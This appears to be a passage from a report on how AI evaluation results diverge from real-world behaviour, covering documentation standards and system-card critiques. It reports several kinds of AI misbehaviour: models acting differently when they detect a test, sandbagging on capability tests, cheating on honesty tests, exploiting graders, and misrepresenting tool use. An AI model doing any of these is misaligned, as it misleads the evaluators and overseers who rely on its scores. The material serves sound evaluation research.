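The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behavior changes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic suppressed internal features of the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

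*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built for studying unspoken awareness of being tested. The researchers counted how often a particular marker appeared in its output. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it was not brought the rate close to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test. The experiment shows that belief about testing can drive behaviour, but the model was designed to make this visible.

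Ordinary models respond to similar cues. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Some prompts suggested that someone might monitor the answers, and others suggested that nobody would. How often a model followed the rule differed between the two by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. An explicit cue is stronger than most clues in a well-made test, so these gaps don't measure how much a model's behavior changes when it works out on its own that it is being tested.

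Other results suggest that awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In CheatBench, agents that voiced suspicion of an honesty test still cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the others. This difference is only a correlation, and suspicion may have been more common in the environments with the most obvious bait.

In a November 2026 study that Infobae describes, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned a test far more often there. Their beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time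 when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but a gap this consistent shows that awareness of a test can make a model look worse as well as better.

Researchers also disagree about why models adapt. Some worry that a model with its own aims behaves well in order to pass the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the model may instead be trying to do what it thinks the researchers expect. Training models to be more sycophantic made them better at detecting signs of a test. In one model, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy raised awareness of being tested about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. The motive matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do when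 it believes nobody is checking, but not for measuring how far a score is from real behaviour.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is a weak check. A model can mention a test and behave no differently, and Anthropic found that recognising a test influenced Sonnet 4.5's behaviour even when the model did not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) relays a warning that internal measurements can also mislead, because they can respond to the format of a prompt instead of to awareness of being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one model's alignment because the model voiced this awareness so often.

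Declining was reasonable if the evaluator had to say how the model would behave in real use. A test that the model recognizes can still reveal a fault worth investigating, and evaluators can use it to compare two versions of a model if both recognize it equally often and change their behaviour in the same way when they do. These conditions are hard to meet. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A small difference in the two models' behaviour could come from that gap alone.

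### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as a possibility. People could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or the model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of deployment.

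Suppose a developer adds strong protections to any model that completes at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that could complete 70% but scores 20% would not get those protections. The 20% is still a valid lower bound on what the model can do, but the developer has treated it as an upper bound. Adding more tasks would not help, because the model could fail those as well.

Odd results can give evaluators reason to check for sandbagging, for example when a model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones that need the same skills. Evaluators can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises far more than so little training should allow. Neither check is conclusive, because models have uneven abilities anyway and the training may teach a new skill. The possibility of sandbagging doesn't make a high score on a dangerous-capability test less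 informative, provided the model didn't cheat. But a low score can rule out the danger only if evaluators also have good evidence that the model was trying.

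## Comparing test results with behaviour outside the test

The retailer knew that its test score was 12 points too high only because staff had checked the assistant's replies to real customers. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how large a distortion is, or even whether it makes a system look better or worse than it is. Evaluators can compare a test with other tests, with records of real use or with a controlled trial on people. Comparing it with other tests is usually the cheapest option, but it provides the least information about behaviour outside the test.

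### Agreement between tests

Suppose another company has also written a customer service test. If both tests measure correct help, they should rank roughly the same assistants near the top. This agreement between measures of the same construct is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires measures of different constructs to agree less. If the retailer's test ranked assistants exactly as an algebra test did, it might be measuring general ability instead of correct help.

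A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* models have no tied ranks, and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, the squared rank differences sum to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

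Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Researchers in other fields usually check a new test against a validated one, but few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks instead. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and ran the models on up to 1,000 items from each. They kept 48 benchmarks after dropping four on which the best models barely beat the median model and four on which formatting problems made their rankings disagree with published ones.

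Many correlations between safety benchmarks of the same kind, whether for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content, were close to zero or negative, so a model's rank on one bias benchmark may reveal little about its rank on another. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Bias may also have several unrelated parts. If so, a developer who reports one bias benchmark has checked only one of them.

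The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as well as rankings within either group agreed with each other. This doesn't matter to a buyer who wants a generally capable model, but the scores give little support to a claim that a model is better at reasoning than its knowledge would suggest. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, and doing so might reveal finer differences. Their method can detect real distinctions, since models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of needless refusal, as the makers of those tests intended.

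The way a benchmark is scored also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each added to the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. A shared format added 0.275 to the correlation, while a shared concept added 0.138. Part of the correlation therefore probably comes from how answers are graded rather than from what the benchmarks are meant to measure, a problem known as construct-irrelevant variance.

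The same approach can identify individual benchmarks that measure the wrong thing. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model guesses whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education and race, and is penalized for differences between groups. More knowledgeable models tended to score worse, perhaps because their guesses reflected past income inequality more accurately. A bank that used this test to find the least prejudiced model for its loan department might therefore choose one that scored well only because it was poorly informed.

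Agreement between tests can't show how far any of them is from real behaviour. If three companies all tested assistants on single questions, and long chats lowered every assistant's accuracy by 12 points, the three rankings could agree perfectly while every score was 12 points too high for long chats. Desai and colleagues included only single-turn benchmarks, so their results can't reveal a distortion that all single-turn tests share. Finding one requires checking how well an evaluation predicts outcomes outside it, which *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) calls predictive validity.

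### Code that passes and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified scores a repair with automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to agree to merge it into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. All but 31 of the repairs had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

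Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the same projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passed the automated tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its repairs on 25%, the raw gap would be 35 points. The adjusted approval rate would be 25/0.68, or about 37%, which would reduce the gap to about 23 points.

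On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7), and the raw gap was 34.9 points. Some repairs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the reported fault.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, described earlier, found the opposite error, that some tests reject correct repairs. The maintainers looked at failed repairs for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid repair. The two results are compatible, because a repair that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. They also concern different target behaviours. Someone who wants to know whether a model can fix bugs would count a clumsy repair that removes the fault as a success, but a project manager who wants to know how much work the model will save would count it as a failure.

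The 24-point gap does not measure what models are unable to do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections. The gap is a good reason not to read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues", but it is weaker evidence about progress. Approval rates appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

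### Forecasts from real conversations

Reviews take up a lot of maintainers' time and cover one kind of work. A developer with millions of users can build an evaluation from what those users write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An AI grader then looks for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies that contain each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same grader examines real conversations with it to check the forecast.

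The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They first checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common and there was also a prediction from an older type of test. The simulation was right in 12 of these cases. The older tests, which used prompts that had previously caused trouble, were right in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

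Forecasting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 but was no better on average, so the result did not support a hypothesis the team had registered in advance. The simulation did better when rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories where this happened.

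The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can work on reducing the differences, but a developer that had relied on this forecast at the time would have badly underestimated how often calculator hacking occurred.

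Real conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests.

Since the same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, comparing them can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If it missed half of all lies in both sets of conversations, the forecast could match the observed rate perfectly while both were half the true rate. The sample also left out business accounts, coding products and conversations with attached files. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The simulation is well suited to finding which everyday faults will get worse with a release, but it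 can't rule out rare, severe failures, so OpenAI considers traditional tests better for those.

### When records of real use mislead

Data from real use can be distorted too, especially data collected for another purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as its example. Companies that test such cars in California have had to report how often the automated system disengaged. The state did not design these reports for comparing companies, although they look like a ranking, and each company chooses its own cars, routes and testing strategy.

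Comparing crash counts requires knowing how far the cars drove. If one company's cars have 10 crashes in a million miles and another's have 20 in four million, the second company has twice as many crashes but half the crash rate. Even the rate could mislead if the second company drives only in dry weather on wide suburban roads. Lin and colleagues consider a study of Waymo's cars stronger evidence because it calculated crash rates over 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver and compared them with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison still depends on how well those benchmarks match the places and conditions in which the cars drove.

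The retailer would face similar problems if it counted complaints instead of checking replies. A customer who wrongly believes that the return period has expired may never find out and so never complain. A busy assistant will also attract more complaints than an equally good one with fewer customers. Complaints can alert staff to a new fault, but they are a poor estimate of accuracy. To estimate accuracy, staff need to check a random sample of replies, including replies to customers who seemed satisfied.

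### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Records of use may not show whether a model causes people to succeed at something, because people who use the model may differ from those who don't. To find out, researchers can assign access to the model at random. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They ran the trial because of concern that a model might help a novice make a dangerous virus.

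The concern was plausible because, by mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. For the trial, Hong and colleagues chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI based on their results on such tests, including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. They used versions without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

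The researchers gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked, without being taught the techniques, on five tasks that together represent the main skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

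So few people succeeded that this result is compatible with considerable benefit or harm. Hong and colleagues calculate that if access to a model had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The groups also differed on measures other than the main outcome. In the cell task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. More of the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

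To use more of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore most consistent with a modest benefit. They are also consistent with no benefit, but they make a tripling of the chance of success unlikely.

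The trial tests whether a model that beats experts on written questions also enables a novice to do the work. Its result can't be subtracted from a test score to give a distortion in points, because the test score measures a model's answers and the trial measures a person's success. Before the results were known, biologists and skilled forecasters expected about 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the central tasks. Both groups did worse than predicted, and the expected doubling did not appear.

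Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the language-model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows how to handle the equipment. The models also made mistakes, often supplying wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task.

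The result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 chatbots had not given novices the skills of virologists, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which may no longer make the sequence errors that held participants back. Users have also had more practice, and some now have tools built for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. A developer can't rule out this danger for a new model by citing the 5.2% figure.

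### Whether the findings outlast the model

The trial illustrates a general objection to comparisons with real behaviour, which is that they arrive too late. By the time anyone knows how far a test was from reality, the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the trial ended in August 2025, and the trial's results appeared the following February. METR's March 2026 comparison likewise included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

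Some patterns do last. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and their main findings held in both groups. Of the 20 rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's forecasts, 9 changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is why assuming no change worked so well as a forecast.

Old conversations can also help predict the behaviour of new models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the misbehaviour rates in these continuations were within a factor of about three of the rates in real use, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. These estimates are precise enough to separate common faults from very rare ones,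 and outsiders can make them without OpenAI's private data. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to work with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. People in 2023 mostly chatted with models, so their conversations contain few of the situations in which an agent goes wrong.

The cause of a gap between test results and behaviour outside the test is much more likely to apply to a new model than a numerical correction is. Subtracting METR's 24 points from a new model's score would assume that it writes code of the same quality as the five older models, and even among those five, GPT-5 wrote clearly weaker code than the Anthropic models. In contrast, automated tests don't check a project's style conventions, whichever model they grade, and a written biology exam doesn't measure skill with a pipette. An evaluator who knows the cause can predict whether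 the next score is likely to be too high or too low, and check a small sample to estimate by how much.

The objection applies only partly to OpenAI's method, because OpenAI makes its forecast before release. The later comparison comes too late for that model, but it adds to a record of how wrong such forecasts tend to be. A developer whose forecast was once off by a factor of 21 could allow for a similar error next time, at least until it had fixed the software responsible. The retailer can build a similar record by checking 500 randomly chosen replies after each update. At an accuracy of 78%, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, so staff would soon notice if the gap between accuracy in the test and in real use had grown from 12 points to 20.

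## How distortion is acknowledged and documented

The retailer's record of checked replies is useful only if it reaches the people who act on the test score. A manager who reads "90%" with a footnote that results may not generalise cannot know that the figure is 12 points too high for real chats. The footnote would be true of almost any test, so it gives her no reason to act differently.

### What a useful statement contains

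A useful statement of distortion gives the source, direction and estimated size of the distortion, the claims it affects and the uses it rules out. The retailer could replace its footnote with this:

> In the test, customers put their whole question in one clear message. Real customers write several messages, correct themselves and refer back to earlier ones. The test score therefore overestimates accuracy in real chats. Staff checked a large random sample of real replies and found 78% correct, against 90% in the test. The score does not support the claim that the assistant answers nine in ten customer questions correctly. It is also unsuitable for deciding whether the assistant can work unsupervised, or for choosing between assistants that nobody has checked in real chats. It can still be used to find which shop policies the assistant gets wrong.

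Knowing only the direction of a distortion is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the retailer requires 85% accuracy and an assistant scores 80% on a test known to inflate its score, the assistant fails, however large the distortion is. If it scores 90%, the retailer also needs to know the size of the distortion to decide.

Often nobody knows the size of the distortion yet. Before launch, the retailer had no real chats to check, but it could have written that the score was probably about 10 points too high, based on 100 chats that staff had acted out. The next tester would know what to measure even if the retailer wrote only "too high, by an unknown amount, because every question is a single message".

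Each source of distortion needs its own entry, because distortions can partly cancel each other out. Suppose the single-message format raises the score by 16 points and outdated reference answers lower it by 4, for a net distortion of 12 points. If staff then correct the reference answers, the score rises from 90% to 94% and the distortion grows to 16 points. A manager who still subtracts 12 would estimate the assistant's real accuracy at 82% instead of 78%.

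### Eval Factsheets

Several groups have designed standard formats for documenting evaluations. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, a proposal from Meta, offer a questionnaire with 27 questions in five sections:

- Basic information covers who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose.
- The section on what it evaluates covers the abilities tested and the kinds of input and output.
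- The section on structure covers where the questions and reference answers came from, how many there are and whether they change over time.
- The section on method covers the grader, the test procedure and the access to the model that testers need.
- Quality and reliability covers validation, baselines, robustness and known limitations.

The question about purpose distinguishes between evaluations used to guide development, choose between models, judge readiness for deployment, or conduct research. The distinction helps readers notice when someone uses a development test to justify a release.

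Known limitations go into a free-text field, and the examples that Bordes and colleagues give vary in usefulness. One is that results may not generalise beyond formal written text. A reader learns the source of the distortion from this, but not whether informal text would raise or lower the score. Their factsheet for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is more helpful because it includes an estimate that 5% of the labels are wrong. A model that gave one answer per photograph and identified every object correctly would score only about 95%, so a reader should give little weight to a difference between 95% and 96%.

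The factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, also lists unsuitable uses. One is judging the quality of production code, because the problems do not test style, documentation or security. METR later found a similar limitation when project maintainers rejected code that had passed automated tests.

A factsheet describes a benchmark rather than a particular run, and Bordes and colleagues intend developers to cite the same factsheet in many model reports. Evaluators therefore have to keep a separate record of the harness and budget used to produce a score.

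### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines a benchmark's description with records of individual runs and details of the models. Its software gathers this information from existing sources because evaluators rarely fill in new forms. For each result, it then looks for the settings needed to repeat the run, counts how many of 28 documentation fields are complete, identifies who reported the score, and compares scores from different reporters.

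The cards also show which measurement a score comes from. For example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis, not its accuracy on the whole MATH benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, usually the maximum output length or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Every record of an agent test lacked the plan and limits of the run. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings and developers had recorded none.

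The median benchmark had only 3 of its 28 documentation fields completed (10.7%), mainly because most benchmarks had no automatically generated description yet. These descriptions supply most of the fields, but they existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a generated description averaged 93% completion and the rest averaged 11%. A benchmark without one could therefore score low even if its makers had documented it well in a paper.

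Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 showed a gap of more than 5 percentage points. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, for instance, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these gaps may be less serious because the 5-point threshold does not account for random error. On a 30-question exam, a difference of two questions exceeds it. Mismatched names can also create gaps. Two scores for "Llama 3.2" on one benchmark were 20.9% and 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the scores may belong to different models.

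The cards leave out decisions made before a run, such as pilot tests, and cover contamination only in free text. They also don't show whether a score is good enough for a particular use. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation. A complete card may not even be useful documentation, because a limitations field containing only "results may not generalise" counts as completed.

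### Releasing the result for every question

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators release the content of each question, the test conditions, the model's response and the score for that response, alongside the overall score. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

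With such data, anyone can calculate how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. The usual measure is the correlation between the score on that question and the total score on all the other questions, across models. A correlation near or below zero suggests a fault. For example, if the retailer's answer key still gave last year's return period, well-informed assistants would fail the question and outdated ones would pass, so the correlation would probably be negative.

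The researchers found a less obvious problem in a test of simple deduction from the bAbI collection. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped questions by which models tended to succeed on them, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. A model's success therefore seems to depend partly on which animals it tends to name, which has nothing to do with deduction and can't be seen from an overall score.

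This kind of analysis can't reveal a distortion that all the questions share, such as the retailer's single-message format.

The main objection is that publishing questions makes contamination worse. The researchers reply that developers can remove questions from their training data more easily if they know what the questions are, and that evaluators could keep some questions back, restrict access or delay publication. These measures are sensible for ordinary benchmarks, although with a long delay, outsiders might find a fault only after the developer has replaced the model. Evaluators can't publish everything from a test on biological weapons, so the proposal covers only releases that are legally and ethically feasible. A second objection is the extra work. Most of it is converting and checking files of responses that evaluators already have, but somebody also has to maintain the shared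 archive.

### STREAM and the reporting of dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, with 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the results that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
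| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the grading method, agreement between graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to get the model's best performance |
| Performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the evaluators obtained them, or the reason for having none |
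| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would overturn it, any notable disagreements |

If publishing a detail could help an attacker, STREAM lets the developer show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM comes closer than the other formats to connecting a score with a decision, because a report has to name the results that would change its conclusion. It covers only benchmark tests, not red teaming or trials with human participants. It also assesses the quality of the reporting rather than the evaluation, so a bad test could meet every criterion if it were clearly described.

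*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did so for 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro for 5 of 19. None of the three contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions.

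All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes some judgement. They did send their assessments to the companies and invite objections. The companies had also written their reports before the standard existed. But Reed and colleagues chose reports that were detailed for their time, so the average report that spring was probably worse.

In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement, although the two versions also used slightly different questions. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not that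 the format might be too easy to separate the models. The test's makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. A full statement of the distortion would now include a warning against using the 59% scores to track progress in virology.

The Gemini report lacked a different kind of context, namely the scores of human experts. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. This comparison was also distorted in the model's favor, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

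### What official guidance covers

Companies increasingly test AI models for dangerous capabilities under public commitments. McCaslin and colleagues described these tests as a key component of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but found no widely used standard for documenting them.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of AI 800-2, guidance meant to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the guidance's practices are voluntary.

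NIST's *New Report* introduces a more technical publication, AI 800-3, about the statistics of benchmark results. It distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Suppose the retailer's assistant always gets 170 of the 200 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its expected score is 90%. If the retailer cares only about these 200 questions, the standard error of one run is about 1.1 percentage points, because only 20 answers can vary. If it cares about all questions of the same kind, the standard error is the 2.1 points calculated earlier. An evaluator who reports the smaller figure with a claim about all such questions overstates the precision of the result.

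NIST CAISI recommends that evaluators state their statistical model explicitly, and it demonstrates one approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. In a simple version, the probability *P* that model *m* answers question *i* correctly follows

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ_*m* + *u*_*i*,

where θ_*m* is the model's ability and *u*_*i* is how easy the question is. The evaluator treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool and estimates how much their difficulty varies. This gives a better account of random error but not of distortion, because the larger pool still contains only questions of the same kind.

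In July 2026, an international network of government AI bodies published a best-practice document that leaves the interpretation of results out of scope (NAAIMES, 2026). That is a reasonable limit for a guide to running tests, but an evaluator could follow the guide closely and still draw a conclusion the results do not support.

### Anthropic's caveats about Claude Opus 4.8

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on the model, contains many frank caveats. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's overall verdict that alignment risk is "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A published critique praises the card's thoroughness and does not claim that the model is unsafe, but argues that in several places Anthropic is more reassuring than its evidence justifies.

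Anthropic acknowledges that a model's written reasoning alone may not be enough for reliable monitoring. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes, it found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5%. This caveat is close to a full distortion statement, with a source (the monitor has access only to text), a direction (the count is too low) and a rough size (a factor of five). The factor is uncertain because the 0.5% includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless and is an average over training, which may not describe the finished model. The critique objects that the caveat does not seem to have made the verdict any less confident.

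Anthropic's second caveat is that the scores might inherit the grader's biases. It used its previous model, Opus 4.7, to score how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles. It largely set this concern aside after testing whether the grader gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's. The critique's objection is that this test detects only favouritism caused by the label. If both models wrongly treat an evasive answer as honest, the grader will pass it under any label. Human graders or another company's model, checking a sample of the same answers, would be more likely to notice the error.

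Anthropic also decided not to write a new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. Yet Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, one of them on evading DNA order screening. Anthropic discounted both results, perhaps with good reason, but a model can be weaker overall and still be more dangerous in one respect. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic similarly argues that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons are good evidence about general ability, but to rule out a specific danger, Anthropic would need to compare the models on the abilities that danger requires.

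The evidence on safeguards has a similar gap. In one cybersecurity test, safeguards cut Opus 4.8's success rate from 78.8% to 1.0%. According to the critique, this shows how the safeguards perform in normal use, but not against someone trying to defeat them. Another result in the card suggests persistence matters. Even with safeguards on, attackers who tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer succeeded within 200 attempts 57% of the time, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. The 1.0% figure is therefore relevant to a company worried about careless employees, but weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop determined criminals.

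### When a disclosure should change the conclusion

If the retailer requires 85% accuracy, publishes the 12-point gap and still lets the assistant work alone, it has disclosed the distortion without acting on it. Other evaluators have acted on distortion. Epoch AI disallowed GPT-6 Astra's over-budget solution, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

A disclosed distortion doesn't have to change the conclusion if it is too small to matter or if other evidence supports the same verdict. Anthropic could point to its monitoring of early users, about 2,600 automated audit sessions, and tests by two outside groups, the UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs. The outside tests best address the worry about biased judges, though they covered fewer scenarios. The audit sessions help less because Claude models conducted and scored them. The sessions also have another weakness, since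 Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 became moderately more willing to help with misuse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

Readers can't tell how heavily Anthropic weighed these problems unless they know what would have changed its rating. STREAM's criterion on what would overturn a conclusion covers this, but none of the three reports from 2025 met it. Suppose Anthropic had announced before testing that it would raise the risk rating if the model tried to exploit its grader in more than 2% of episodes. Readers could then see that the rating would stay the same if the monitor missed four cases in five, which would put the estimate at 0.5%, but would rise if it missed 24 in 25, which would put the estimate at 2.5%.

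## What it means for an evaluation to be adequate for a purpose

Suppose the retailer had used its 200 single questions to choose between its assistant and a rival, and the one it picked turned out to be more accurate in real chats. The test led to the right choice this time, but it might have led to the wrong one in half of all similar cases. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) defines two kinds of adequacy, one for succeeding in a particular case and one for succeeding reliably across similar cases.

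### Success once and reliable success

A tool is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

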